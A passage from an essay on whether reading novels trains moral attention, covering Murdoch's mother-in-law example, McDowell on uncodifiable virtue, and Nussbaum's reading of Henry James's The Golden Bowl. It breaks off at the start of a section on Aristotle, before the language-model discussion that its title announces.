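# Do Novels Train Moral Attention? Nussbaum, Murdoch and Booth, and What a Language Model Could Learn from Text

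## The argument in outline and where it came from

In the later twentieth century, three writers gave related and fairly specific answers to the old question of whether reading fiction can make someone morally better. Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) was a British philosopher who also published twenty-six novels. Martha Nussbaum is an American philosopher who starts from Aristotle, and Wayne Booth (1921–2005) was an American literary critic at the University of Chicago. All three looked for a novel's moral worth in what happens to the reader's perception, imagination or desires during reading, rather than in a lesson the reader could copy out at the end. Murdoch and Nussbaum are both interested in moral attention, the effort to see a person or situation accurately and fairly, and both treat that effort as itself part of acting well.

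Suppose two guests at a birthday party both believe that one ought to help a friend in trouble. Their friend Ruth has brought a present and says she is fine. One guest notices that after an hour she still has her coat on, and that she changes the subject when someone mentions her husband. He suggests a walk and misses the rest of the party. The other guest likes Ruth just as much and would gladly have gone with her, but it never occurred to him that there was anything to do.

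The Oxford philosopher John McDowell (1979) uses a similar case in *Virtue and Reason*, in which someone gives up a pleasant party to talk to a friend. McDowell explains the act by the combination of a concern for one's friends and an awareness that this friend is in trouble and open to comfort. The second guest has the concern but lacks the awareness. Ruth's coat is a morally salient particular, a concrete detail of a situation that bears on what one should do or feel and that a general rule, such as one about friendship, may leave out.

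### Rules and choices

English-language moral philosophers in the 1950s had little to say about the difference between the two guests. The leading figure at Oxford was R. M. Hare, who argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that a moral statement is a prescription, an instruction that the speaker is ready to issue to everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* sets out the assumptions that Hare shared with many of his contemporaries. They held that everyone inhabits the same world of facts and that values come from people rather than from that world. They thought ethics was about which acts to perform and on what principles, and that a person's inner life mattered only so far as it led to decision and action. These assumptions make it hard even to describe what the second guest got wrong, since he made no bad choice and broke no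 principle that he knew to apply.

In *The Idea of Perfection*, published in The Yale Review, Murdoch gave her own sketch of the moral agent that such philosophers had in mind. This agent is like a customer who enters a shop entirely free, assesses the goods objectively, and chooses. She based the sketch mostly on quotations from one philosopher, Stuart Hampshire, and admitted that not everyone agreed with his view. Nussbaum (2003), in *Literature and Ethical Theory*, describes her target more carefully. She recalls that around 1980 the dominant approaches were the Kantian, which tests an act by whether its principle could hold for everyone, and the Utilitarian, which looks at the total welfare the act produces. She points out that both traditions include a good deal of writing about character and the inner life, which graduate courses neglected. Her complaint is therefore largely about what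 the profession chose to read, and a Kantian could accept much of it.

Part of the quarrel was about thick concepts, words such as "vulgar", "spontaneous" or "cruel" that describe and evaluate at once. Thin terms such as "good" and "right" evaluate but give almost no description. Murdoch spoke of "secondary moral words", and Bernard Williams later made "thick" the usual label. Hare's approach separates a thick word's description from its evaluation, so that "rude" picks out a kind of behaviour and the speaker adds the disapproval. Bergqvist explains that Philippa Foot, a friend of Murdoch's, tried the opposite order and understood the thin words through the thick ones. Hilary Putnam, who credited Murdoch, later argued that nobody can separate the description from the evaluation.

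This disagreement matters for Murdoch's best-known example, in which a mother-in-law stops thinking of her daughter-in-law as undignified and starts thinking of her as spontaneous. On Hare's view she has taken a new attitude to the same facts, while on Murdoch and Putnam's view she may have learned something true about her daughter-in-law.

### From choice to vision

Murdoch first proposed the alternative in "Vision and Choice in Morality", written for a 1956 symposium in Aberystwyth with the philosopher R. W. Hepburn. Hepburn had argued that trying to shape one's life into a meaningful pattern can be a genuine moral activity. Murdoch agreed but wanted to go further, because he still treated understanding and reflection as preliminaries to choosing. Gomes, in *Iris Murdoch*, quotes her claim that moral differences are "differences of vision not of choice". Widdows (2023) explains that, on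 this view, a choice is a symptom, and to assess it properly one must first know how the person thinks and feels about the world and what matters to her.

Murdoch repeatedly called "vision" a metaphor, and she did not believe in a special moral sense alongside sight and hearing. Gomes suggests that she used the word to mean both a person's whole outlook on life and their awareness of a reality outside themselves. On this reading, a person's outlook determines how much of that reality they are aware of.

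Nussbaum took a similar thought from Aristotle, who remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that no general account can settle questions such as how angry someone may get before he deserves blame. The answer depends on the particulars, he says, and "the discernment rests with perception". Nussbaum uses "perception" to mean picking out what matters in a particular situation and responding to it with both thought and feeling. She calls Aristotle's dictum cryptic. It is hardly an argument as it stands, but McDowell supplied one.

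### McDowell's case against a moral code

McDowell begins with kindness. A kind person behaves kindly when the situation requires it, and does so because he is aware that it does. McDowell describes this as a reliable sensitivity to the requirements that situations impose on behaviour, and he counts the awareness it produces as knowledge. His thesis of uncodifiability is that no one could write this knowledge down as universal principles from which, given the plain facts of a case, the right act could be deduced. However subtle and thoughtful the code, there will be cases where applying it mechanically strikes its own author as wrong, even if she has not changed her mind about anything.

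Much of the article answers the worry that a person whose judgements follow no stateable rule may be merely reacting case by case rather than judging consistently. McDowell replies with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and who, after 1000, continues with 1004, 1008. The pupil's earlier answers were all correct, but they were also compatible with this continuation, because any finite run of answers can be continued in more than one way. Supposing that he has a rule in his head does nothing to support our confidence that he will go on as we do. McDowell thinks that confidence rests on a shared human sense of what is similar to what. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, the lack of a formula cannot by itself show that a moral judgement is arbitrary.

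McDowell replaces the formula with salience. The friend's distress, the host's feelings and a promise to stay for the speeches might each move a decent guest at a party. A fixed ranking of such concerns would be another code, so McDowell rules that out as well. The virtuous person sees one of these facts as the one to act on, and seeing it that way silences the rest. Silencing is stronger than outweighing, because while Ruth needs company, the pleasure of the party is no reason at all to stay. A guest who had to overcome a wish to stay would show self-control but not yet virtue. That is a very high standard, and one can doubt it while accepting that some people notice more than others.

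The same article gives a reason to doubt that novels can improve readers morally through sympathy alone. Sometimes the important fact is that a person has a right to something, even though granting it will upset somebody else. Someone who was only gentle with people's feelings would get such a case wrong. For McDowell, genuine kindness includes the sensitivity that makes a person fair, and he concludes that the virtues are all aspects of a single ability. A reader whom fiction made more responsive to distress, but no better at telling when distress should not decide the matter, would have acquired only part of that ability.

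The case for novels does not need everything McDowell claims. He says uncodifiability will seem plausible to an unprejudiced eye, and his arguments remove a reason for doubting it but do not prove it. A defender of rules can reply that moral principles list the considerations for and against an act and were never meant to produce verdicts mechanically. But even someone with a complete rulebook would have to notice that Ruth's evening is a case of a friend in trouble, and both guests already had the rule about friends in trouble. If morality is uncodifiable, people also need perception to settle which of several facts they have already noticed should decide what they do.

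McDowell hardly discusses how anyone acquires this ability, and his article does not discuss novels. He observes that when someone has no argument left but "don't you see?", a skilful description of the case sometimes helps the other person see it. Much of a novelist's work is describing cases skilfully.

### Ethical criticism and its return

Ethical criticism means judging and discussing literary works partly by their bearing on how to live. Gregory, in *Redefining Ethical Criticism*, thinks that most commentary on literature started from this concern for some 2,500 years, from Plato's attack on tragedy to the Victorians. He wants to revive the practice but concedes that it deserved its bad reputation. One of his examples is Elizabeth Rigby's 1848 attack on *Jane Eyre*, which she thought was anti-Christian and shared the spirit of rebellion then widespread in Europe.

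The New Critics, who dominated the teaching of literature from the 1920s to the 1960s, trained students to contemplate a poem disinterestedly, but did not fully do so themselves. Cleanth Brooks insisted that nobody asks a poet to conform to readers' beliefs, yet he ended an essay on a war poem by remarking, without explanation, that those who share in its insight doubtless become better citizens.

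Booth's technical analysis of narrative was very influential, but reviewers repeatedly attacked the last chapter of *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), where he suggested that some techniques raise moral difficulties that critics cannot dismiss. Their main objection, according to Gregory, reflected the prevailing view that art and morality are separate.

Murdoch's *The Idea of Perfection* dates from the following year. She collected it with two other essays in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), which philosophers read widely, although Nussbaum thinks they did not entirely absorb its lessons. In 1980, a year after McDowell's article, Nussbaum gave a paper to the American Philosophical Association on *The Golden Bowl*, Henry James's novel about a wife who gradually discovers her husband's affair. She remembers this as a somewhat peculiar thing for a young philosopher to do at the time, and *New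 Literary History* published the paper in 1983. Booth returned to the subject at book length in *The Company We Keep* (1988), where he compares books to friends. In *Love's Knowledge*, Nussbaum (1990) collected her papers on literature and made her boldest claim, that nobody can state her conception of ethics completely and appropriately without using forms of writing usually called literary.

### The four premises

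Put together, these writings suggest an argument that none of the three sets out in quite this form:

1. Acting well depends on perceiving morally salient particulars.
2. Such perception is an achievement, and a person can improve at it.
3. Some novels, by their form, exercise it in the reader.
4. What the reader exercises lasts, and carries over to real people.

If all four are true, reading such novels can help a person to act well. The argument also depends on "perception" meaning the same ability throughout, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Nobody at the party pointed out the coat, but a novelist who mentions a coat has already picked it out from everything else in the room, so the reader only has to understand the hint.

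Nussbaum holds all four premises, with reservations about the last two. She limits her claims to a few works she loves and others that may share their relevant properties. She is also cautious about carry-over. Readers who follow the heroine of *The Golden Bowl* in her struggle to see accurately display virtues that, in Nussbaum's phrase, they "may then at least aim at" in their own lives, where bias makes the struggle harder. Yet she wants novels of this sort to form a big part of the education of citizens and public servants, and a government that took her advice would presumably want readers to achieve these virtues, not merely aim at them. Her case does not rest entirely on carry-over, because she regards the reader's acts of attention as valuable moral activity in themselves. She grants that plenty of fiction reinforces crude stereotypes, and bad habits of attention should carry over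 from reading if good ones do.

Murdoch clearly holds the first two premises, and her view is stronger than the first. She thinks that trying to see another person justly has moral worth even if no outward act ever follows. She also thinks people can always improve at this, since perfect understanding of someone else is a standard they can aim at but never reach. The main obstacle is fantasy, a person's investment in false ideas about other people. She says more about what great art shows, which is how things look to someone free of such fantasy, than about what reading novels trains. The premises about exercise and carry-over are at most implicit in her work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sometimes denied in interviews that her novels and her philosophy had anything to do with each other.

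Booth fits the scheme only in part. He is concerned with the company a reader keeps. While reading, the reader lives with the book's implied author, the person one infers from the choices in the text, as distinct from the actual writer, and comes to want what the story leads him to want. This is a version of the third premise, with desire in place of Nussbaum's perception. Booth offers no theory of moral perception to support the first two premises, and he does not need much of the fourth, because time spent with a bad companion is badly spent, whatever the reader does afterwards.

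## Murdoch: attention as a just and loving look at another person

Murdoch explained what she meant by attention mostly through the example of a mother-in-law who changes her mind about her daughter-in-law, in a way that a neighbour watching the family would not have noticed. She gave the example in a lecture before publishing it in *The Idea of Perfection*.

### M and D

Murdoch calls the mother-in-law M and the daughter-in-law D. M finds D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, brusque, sometimes positively rude and "always tiresomely juvenile". She thinks her son has married beneath him. She is also a very correct person who behaves beautifully to D and never lets her opinion show. M could easily have kept this grievance for life and gone on seeing D as the silly, vulgar girl who married her son.

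But M is intelligent, well-intentioned and capable of self-criticism. In the passage that Katsafanas (2024) quotes in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, she tells herself that she is old-fashioned and certainly jealous, and that she may be prejudiced, narrow-minded and snobbish. Then she says, "Let me look again." At this point she knows only that she is the sort of person who might have been unfair to D.

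M observes D, or simply thinks about her, and her view gradually changes. She discovers D to be "not vulgar but refreshingly simple, not undignified but spontaneous", and delightfully youthful where she had seemed juvenile. Both descriptions in each pair could apply to much the same behaviour, such as bursting into a conversation. M has replaced one set of thick concepts with another. If she had only moved D from "bad" to "good", she would have judged D more favourably without seeing her differently.

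### What the stipulations do

Murdoch opens the essay by describing two movements in philosophy, one towards elaborate theory and one back to obvious facts. McTaggart says that time is unreal, and Moore replies that he has just had his breakfast. Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, suggests that the example of M and D serves the same purpose as Moore's reply. Most people would say without hesitation that M has learned something about D and that it matters morally, but two theories of the time made this very hard to say.

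According to the behaviourism Murdoch had in mind, a thought that never shows in speech or action is at best a shadow of what people publicly say and do. On that view, only M's manners could be morally assessed. Murdoch therefore stipulates that they are perfect both before and after the change. A reader who still thinks something morally important has happened must be responding to something other than M's conduct.

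Murdoch adds that D may have gone abroad or died. Otherwise someone could say that D had grown up a little, or that M's new opinion matters because the two will get along better. With D gone, the change must be in M's mind, and M cannot act on it towards D.

A behaviourist could still reply that M's dispositions have changed, since she would now say something different about D to a friend she trusted. Gilbert Ryle, the leading behaviourist at Oxford, understood mental words in terms of such dispositions. But this reply describes M only before and after the change. Murdoch wants to count the difficult work M does in between, on and off, as moral activity.

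The other theory is non-cognitivism, the view that moral words express attitudes and do not describe anything. D's absence matters here too, because it means that M gets no new information. Yet Murdoch says that M discovers D to be spontaneous. If M has learned something without acquiring any new neutral facts, then thick words can fit a person well or badly, and there is more to know about D than the neutral facts.

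This half of the argument is weaker. Hare could accept the whole story up to its last step, and the stipulation that M learns no new facts suits him, since on his view only her attitude has changed. The example cannot prove that M made a discovery, because Murdoch wrote the discovery into it. Murdoch does have support from the reader's readiness to say that M had misunderstood D. As Gomes observes, she recommends her picture partly by appeal to what we are "irresistibly inclined to say". Hare then has to explain why M's old opinion looks like a mistake and not like a taste she has outgrown. He could try to do so by saying, for instance, that M now disapproves of her earlier attitude.

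### Weil, fantasy and the kestrel

Murdoch borrowed the word "attention" from Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher and political activist who became a kind of Christian mystic. She read Weil in the early 1950s and reviewed her *Notebooks* in 1956. In the London Review of Books, James Wood traces the turn in Murdoch's thought to this reading. Murdoch praised Weil for avoiding both the English ethics of "act and choice" and existentialism, whose promise of total freedom Murdoch now found too consoling. According to the *Iris Murdoch Review* (2018), she later supervised a doctorate on Weil, and she wrote in a letter that her novel *The Unicorn* was "full of Simone Weil", though apparently few readers noticed.

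Weil thought that attention should ultimately be directed at God, and that a person attends by emptying herself and waiting for a truth to appear. Murdoch, who defines attention as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality", dropped God and put more weight on effort, although scholars disagree about how much more. In Murdoch's example, the mother-in-law M has to keep deciding to look again at her daughter-in-law.

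M has to make an effort to see D justly because fantasy distorts her view. Murdoch took from Freud a picture of the mind as a system of largely mechanical, self-centred energy that constantly daydreams to protect itself from pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from ordinary self-interest, which means putting one's own welfare before other people's. M is not selfish in that way, since she takes nothing from D and treats her generously. But her jealousy makes her see D as a girl whose marriage to her son is an outrage.

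Murdoch calls the escape from this daydream unselfing, an idea she drew from Weil's *décréation*. In her best-known illustration, which involves no other person, she imagines looking out of a window in a resentful mood, brooding over some injury to her prestige, when she notices a hovering kestrel. For a moment there is only the bird, and when she returns to the injury it seems less important. This takes hardly any effort, since the kestrel neither flatters nor threatens her. M's task is much harder because she is jealous of D, the person she is trying to see justly. Murdoch does not think willpower is usually enough in such cases. She credits Christianity with seeing that people need outside help to become better, and she looks for that help in whatever can hold a person's attention for its own sake.

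Murdoch also thought that this inner work largely settles what people later do. She writes, "I can only choose within the world I can see". Someone may fail to notice that a situation calls for attention, like the guest who never wondered about Ruth's coat. She may notice and try to attend, but keep returning to her own grievances. Or she may keep the other person in view and still see her falsely. One of Murdoch's examples is a mother who must decide whether to throw auntie out, and who has to consider each member of the family carefully. If years of irritation have led the mother to see auntie only as a nuisance, she will be choosing between ways of getting rid of her. Murdoch therefore connects freedom much more with seeing accurately than with the moment of decision.

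### How a concept deepens

M could not have revised her view without words for what she came to see, and Murdoch thought people can keep improving their grasp of such words all their lives. A child may learn "love" from the nursery rhyme in which the lamb follows Mary to school because it loves her. The child has learned a real use of the word, and public rules govern it, since anyone who ignored them would be talking about something else. But a person has a different idea of love at forty than she had at twenty. Jamieson continues the rhyme with a former lover who follows Mary around as the lamb did, against her wishes, which most adults will call obsession. Often one man's fits of jealousy force someone to distinguish love from obsession, and in doing so she both sees him more clearly and improves her concept of love.

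Murdoch had described a similar struggle in an earlier essay, "Thinking and Language", where she tries to say what it was like to read a poem by John Clare. She borrows words from touch and space, describing a "smooth delicate suspense" and then a "chaotic expansion". Saying that the poem had lines and a rhyme scheme would have been true, but it wouldn't have conveyed her experience. In her view, neither her own experience nor another person's character can be grasped immediately. This separates her from the intuitionists of the previous generation, such as W. D. Ross, who believed that people could know basic moral principles directly.

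As a result, two people may both know the ordinary meaning of "courage" and yet see different things in the same situation. Murdoch accepted that this made her view less "democratic" than some philosophers would like. An obvious danger is that anyone losing an argument can claim to have the deeper concept. Katsafanas imagines a bored, disaffected man who reads websites that blame women for his unhappiness. He acquires an elaborate set of ideas, and a colleague who used to seem unremarkable now looks oppressive to him. His vision has changed along with his concepts, for the worse.

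That man got his picture of women from other people, and M presumably got her ideas of vulgarity from the English class system, but Murdoch treats M's snobbery as a private fault. Nussbaum complained in 2001 that Murdoch seemed to have almost no interest in the social and political causes of distorted vision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that she neglects the stereotypes people absorb without choosing to. In an example that Jamieson takes from the philosopher Alice Crary, a man keeps suggesting to a woman who works for him that they go for drinks, and she makes light-hearted excuses. An observer who does not understand how the man's power over her job limits her freedom to refuse may see harmless flirtation, however kindly he looks. Murdoch's account can accommodate this, since M might have asked herself where her standards came from. But the observer lacks knowledge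 about the position of women at work, and he is more likely to get it from other people than from trying to be less selfish.

### How M could know

Murdoch tells her readers that M is not deluding herself, but M has no such assurance. A woman who had talked herself into liking D to keep peace in the family might feel exactly as M does.

M has some evidence for her new opinion of D, because it goes against her jealousy, a bias she knows about, while the old one suited it. But other biases may favour the new opinion, since she may enjoy thinking of herself as broad-minded. Detail is a better test. Murdoch says that false conceptions tend to be stereotyped and unconnected, while true ones combine fair judgement with a greater awareness of detail. If M now remembers times when D's bluntness put a nervous guest at ease, which she had forgotten while she thought D rude, then her new description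 accounts for more than the old one did. Murdoch mentions that it might also help M to ask someone who knew D and whose way of thinking M could begin to understand. Jamieson imagines M's son telling his mother what charms him about his wife. M would then have to consider seriously that he may see something she cannot, and resist the explanation that the girl has bewitched him.

The stipulations that make the example useful against behaviourism also remove most of these checks. If D is dead, M cannot find out whether the new description fits the next thing D does, and her details come from memories formed while she was jealous. Murdoch even says that M could not do what she does in conversation with another person. The example supports the claim that a private change of mind can be a moral improvement, but it leaves M with very little to help her tell whether hers is one. Katsafanas thinks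 that Murdoch was trying to free people from bad ways of seeing and never meant to supply a test for the right one.

### Love, justice and accuracy

Murdoch need not mean that a loving gaze is just a generous one, even though every new word M finds for D is a compliment. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a person can pay loving attention to someone while fully recognising her faults. M might have looked again and decided that D really was rude, and that this was because she was frightened of M. M's attention would still be loving, because she would be considering the whole of D.

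Even so, a person can have some of the qualities that Murdoch puts together without having the others. Julius King, in her novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, sees his acquaintances' vanity very accurately, but he is neither loving nor just, and he uses what he sees to manipulate and hurt them. It also seems possible to be just without love, as when the members of a tribunal are scrupulously fair to somebody they find tiresome. Murdoch allowed for something like this in *Metaphysics as a Guide to Morals* (1992). She came to think that duties, such as the duty not to lie, bind people whether or not they are seeing anyone lovingly at the time.

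People who love but see badly are more of a problem for Murdoch. Some of her readers, such as Cathy Mason, hold that love in her sense puts a person in touch with reality. Katsafanas disagrees, and argues against them from Murdoch's novels. He finds that she associates better vision with attention, unselfing, a deeper grasp of concepts, and love, and he argues that someone can have all of these and still be deluded. His main example is Harriet Gavender in *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine*. Harriet has never suspected that her husband has had a mistress for nine years and has an eight-year-old son with her. When he confesses, she thinks at once of how much he must have suffered. She forgives him, is tempted to call the affair a "scrape", and tries to love the mistress as well. After he leaves her, she offers herself to a neighbour, then to a friend, and then wants to find Magnus, a man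 who does not exist.

A defender of Murdoch can answer that Harriet is not selfless. Her friend Edgar tells her that she is trying to spare herself, and her need to be needed looks like the kind of fantasy Murdoch warns against. That seems right about Harriet. But if every loving person who gets things wrong is said not to have loved selflessly enough, then "selfless love sees truly" is true only by definition, and it cannot help M decide whether to trust her new view. Murdoch herself wrote that love is capable of infinite degradation and is "the source of our greatest errors".

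Katsafanas goes further and suggests that a loving view may be better than an accurate one. In *The Black Prince*, Bradley Pearson, an unsuccessful writer of fifty-eight, falls in love with Julian, the young daughter of his friends. Her parents see a flighty girl, while he sees someone of incomparable worth and cannot get anyone else to see it. Katsafanas compares him to a parent who finds a newborn precious when an impartial observer sees a slimy, howling creature. The comparison does not quite work, because the parent can admit that the baby is slimy and still find it precious, whereas Bradley is wrong or careless about plain matters. He lies to Julian about his age and takes no interest in what she is like, and she asks whether he is sure that she is the one he loves. The baby example is good evidence that love can add something to an accurate view, but it does not show that love makes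 up for an inaccurate one.

Katsafanas has better support for denying that Murdoch believed in a single best view of D. Murdoch says that the reality just attention reveals is the same for everyone only in "some very remote and ideal sense". So M's new view can be better than her old one even if another fair-minded person, with a different history, would describe D in different words.

### Whether the vision is distinctively moral

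Gomes points out that "moral vision" could mean vision of moral things, as colour vision is vision of colours, or vision that is itself moral, as blurry vision is itself blurry. Murdoch says things that fit both readings. M becomes aware of qualities in D that matter to how one should regard her, and people might praise M for the effort this takes.

Gomes thinks neither reading is quite right. Murdoch says that fantasy can keep us from seeing a blade of grass just as it can keep us from seeing a person, so the object need not be moral. The words M ends up with, such as "simple" and "youthful", are ordinary. Murdoch even suggests that we can go on learning the concept of red without end, as a painter might tell someone who thought he already knew what red was. Gomes concludes that Murdoch recognises only one kind of vision, the attempt to see individual things and people as they are, which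 she measures against an ideal of perfect understanding.

Murdoch therefore does not have to show that fiction develops a special moral faculty, but her account also makes novels only one of many activities that can train moral attention. One of her examples of moral discipline is learning Russian, where the student has to submit to something that exists independently of her and her wishes. Any advantage novels have over learning Russian is presumably that they are about people.

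### One opinion or a changed person

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell was not impressed by M. He was interested in moral change in which people come to see themselves, and therefore what is possible in their world, quite differently. His example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who leaves her husband and children to find out whether she or the world is right. He thought M had overcome her snobbery in one case, and he saw no reason to generalise from it.

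Jamieson has two replies. First, M does put herself in question. When she says that she may be snobbish, she does not yet know whether it is true, just as Nora does not yet know whether she is right to leave. Both women show what Murdoch calls humility, a "selfless respect for reality", which she distinguishes from having a low opinion of oneself. Second, Murdoch says that as we look "our concepts themselves are changing", so M does more than reclassify D. She comes to understand better the difference between being spontaneous and being undignified, and can use that understanding when she meets other people.

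Jamieson concedes that the example, read alone, permits Cavell's interpretation. Niklas Forsberg adds that M may look again because she was already decent and self-critical, in which case the episode expresses her character rather than changing it. Cavell seems to be right about the example and Jamieson about the theory behind it. Murdoch never says how M later gets on with other noisy young women. If getting one person right improves the concepts we use for everyone, getting a fictional character right might do the same for readers. But if M's progress stops at D, there is less reason to expect a reader's progress to extend beyond the book.

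### What good novelists do

In "The Sublime and the Good" (1959) Murdoch describes love as "the extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real", and she thinks that art and morals both depend on it. A novelist's task is therefore much like M's. She has to let her characters be people with concerns of their own, even though it would be easier to make them serve her wishes or her argument. Murdoch thought that Scott, Jane Austen, George Eliot and Tolstoy did this best. Their novels contain many characters, each at the centre of their own life, whom the reader never fully knows.

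Murdoch revised Kant's idea of the sublime to fit her account of attention. Kant had connected the sublime with vast or formless nature, and Murdoch asked who "cares what sort of emotions Kant experienced in the Alps". In her version, people feel the sublime when they try to take in the endless variety of other human beings and find that they cannot.

Most twentieth-century fiction disappointed Murdoch. *Character and Liberalism* summarises her complaint in *Against Dryness* (Murdoch 1961) about two kinds of novel. The "journalistic" novel is a shapeless heap of facts, often with a daydream running through it. The "crystalline" novel is a small, perfect object whose author cares more about form than about how varied people are. Elsewhere she criticises Sartre's *La Nausée*, in which other people appear mostly as menacing extensions of the hero's own mind. Her remedy is contingency, the accidental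 side of life that fits nobody's plan. "Real people are destructive of myth", she writes, and contingency is destructive of fantasy. This seems plausible because a fantasy arranges everything around a wish, so a character who wants something inconvenient, or who is simply irrelevant to the wish, is hard to fit into it.

Bad art instead consoles. It confirms the audience's prejudices and gives author and reader a world arranged as they would like it. Murdoch took this danger seriously enough to write *The Fire and the Sun* (1977) about Plato's reasons for banishing artists. She agrees with Plato that art can easily serve the ego, but she thinks good artists can resist this. In a passage quoted in *Fury and Technique*, she says art and philosophy should both overcome "personal fantasy and egoistic anxiety" and separate things justly. The imagination tends to merge everything, and "obsession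 shrinks reality to a single pattern".

Murdoch's own novels did not obviously meet her standard. Pearson (1962), in *Iris Murdoch and the Romantic Novel*, remarks that he had always thought of her as a romantic novelist, and yet "Against Dryness" attacks romanticism. This suggests that understanding the standard is not enough to meet it, even for Murdoch, who set it. That is no objection to the standard, which she expected to be very hard to meet.

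### Showing attention and training it

It is less clear what all this does for a reader. Murdoch's most explicit claim is that good art "shows us how difficult it is to be objective", because it lets us see how different the world looks to someone who is. Readers of George Eliot see her characters as a patient and fair person would, and may realise how seldom they see their own relatives that way. This claim is about what great novels display, and a reader can learn what good attention looks like without getting better at it.

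The stronger claim is that reading trains the ability. The Marginalian (2019), an online magazine, attributes to Murdoch the view that nature and art "uniquely train us" in unselfing, but in the words it quotes, she calls beauty "an occasion for" it. An occasion for unselfing need not have a lasting effect. The kestrel makes one grievance seem smaller on one afternoon, and Murdoch does not say that people who watch birds become less resentful.

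Murdoch comes closer to the stronger claim elsewhere. She says our ability to act well when the time comes depends "partly, perhaps largely, upon the quality ...". If good novels are among the things people habitually attend to, they should make some difference to how those people act. This effect seems to depend on what fills their minds, and doesn't require them to become more skilful at anything.

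Jamieson supplies the missing account of how attention could be trained. Murdoch follows Plato in thinking that we love beauty by instinct, though we do not love our daughters-in-law that way. In Jamieson's account, a beautiful novel makes readers want to understand people who are hard to understand. They judge a character, find that the judgement does not fit, and have to revise it. Jamieson believes that this prepares them to look again at people outside the book, but that it depends on how they read. Students who learn to summarise or master a text may get no practice in having their judgements upset. Jamieson's account is coherent and close to Murdoch's in spirit, but it is a proposal about education, and she offers no evidence that readers change in this way.

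Murdoch was reluctant to give novelists such a job. At the start of "Against Dryness" she denies offering any precise picture of the writer's function, and says it is to write the best book he can. In a 1968 interview with The London Magazine, she says that artists should not worry about looking after society, although a novelist who works honestly will tell many important truths about it.

Murdoch's example also gives a reason for caution about training. M had to look again at someone she was jealous of, and nothing attracted her to the task. A reader of *Middlemarch* has George Eliot's help on every page and no reason to be jealous of Dorothea Brooke. Bradley Pearson has devoted his life to literature, but he still deceives Julian and is not curious about what she is like. Nussbaum, whose reading of the novel Katsafanas discusses, thinks Bradley does come to see Julian more truly, but only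 afterwards, in the book he writes about her. If she is right, Bradley learned to attend to Julian by writing a novel, which decades of reading novels had not taught him to do.

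## Nussbaum: perceiving what matters in a particular situation

Nussbaum (1985), in *'Finely Aware and Richly Responsible'*, takes her main example of attention from Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*. The scene also involves a family, but here two people are looking at each other. By the end of their conversation, they have more or less agreed to live on different continents.

Adam Verver, a very rich American widower who collects art, lives in England with his daughter Maggie. She marries Amerigo, an Italian prince with no money, and then, worried that her father will be lonely, encourages him to marry her friend Charlotte Stant. Neither Maggie nor her father knows that Charlotte and Amerigo used to be lovers. The Ververs go on spending most of their time together, and Charlotte and Amerigo resume the affair. Maggie finds out partly through a gilded crystal bowl with a hidden crack,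 which Charlotte and Amerigo had looked at in a shop just before her wedding. She makes no scene. She falsely assures Charlotte that she has no complaint against her, and slowly wins her husband back while everyone behaves as if nothing were wrong. In the end Adam takes Charlotte to live in America. First Things' *Henry James and the Heavenly Light* treats the cracked bowl as an emblem of the perfect union that people hope for in love but cannot have in a flawed world.

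### The conversation on the bench

Adam and Maggie settle all this without mentioning the affair. They have slipped away from their guests one July afternoon to sit under a tree in the park. James first shows how much they would both like to keep things as they are. Maggie feels as if they had paddled away in a boat from the shore where husbands and wives live, and she wonders why they couldn't always live in a boat.

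Next in the conversation, in the second volume of Project Gutenberg's *The Golden Bowl*, Maggie says something about her marriage that she hadn't meant to discuss. She tells her father, Adam, that people who love a little are hardly jealous and people who love more are fiercely jealous, but when you love in the deepest way you are "beyond everything, and nothing can pull you down". Adam hears the passion in this, and it suggests to him "a creature consciously floating and shining in a warm summer sea", at home among dangers and unable to sink except in play. James adds that Adam has probably never given or received such rapture. Although Adam might easily have felt old or envious, he reflects that his own swimming is over but he can sit within sight of the water and enjoy hers, and that she might never have had it without him.

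The philosopher Jane Singleton writes in *Henry James* that Adam now perceives Maggie's sexuality and free maturity. For Nussbaum, this is the moment when he comes to see his daughter as a grown woman.

Maggie also has to notice what her father is doing. When she tells him that she is sacrificing him, he asks, "But to what in the world?" She sees that he is watching her lips in case she says her husband's name, which would confirm what he suspects, and that he is offering to be the one who gives way. So she answers that she sacrifices him to everything and everyone, and that she takes the consequences of his marriage as perfectly natural. A little later he says, as though she had provoked him into it, that her way of talking makes him want to "ship back" to American City, his home town, with Charlotte, and she lets him treat the move as his own idea.

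As he stands in front of her with his hands in his pockets, she sees a strong, successful man who is sure of himself, "a great and deep and high little man", though it would be natural for her now to pity him. She finds that loving him tenderly is no different from being proud of him. She tells him that she believes in him more than in anyone, and they embrace without crying.

### Why the picturing counts as an act

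It is true that Adam let Maggie go, but the same could be said of a father who did so resentfully, who made sure his daughter knew what he was giving up, or who had grown tired of her. Adam's act is good partly because Maggie never has to ask for it and can go on respecting him afterwards. He manages this because of how he has come to picture her.

Nussbaum goes further and says that the picturing is itself a moral act. In a passage Singleton quotes, she says that such picturings and feelings have "a moral value that is not reducible to that of the overt acts" they lead to. Adam has known for years that Maggie is a married adult, but knowing it made little difference to how he lived with her. He takes the fact in when he pictures her in the sea. He could have done this badly, by dwelling on what he was about to lose. Imagining her happy and free in the water, with himself content on the beach,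 already means giving up some of his claim on her. Nussbaum agrees with Murdoch that such inner work has value, though Adam's new view of Maggie, unlike M's new view of D, leads directly to a large decision.

James is less certain than Nussbaum about what Adam is thinking, though this does not spoil her example. He writes only that something of all this "might have been" present to Adam, and he tells most of the second volume from Maggie's side. The image may be partly Maggie's hopeful guess about her father's thoughts. In that case, she deserves much of the credit for imagining that he could see her so generously.

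### Goods that do not share a scale

Nussbaum thinks Aristotle can explain why neither of them could have worked out what to do by calculation or from a principle. In *The Discernment of Perception*, she sets his account of practical wisdom against modern theories that try to make choice scientific.

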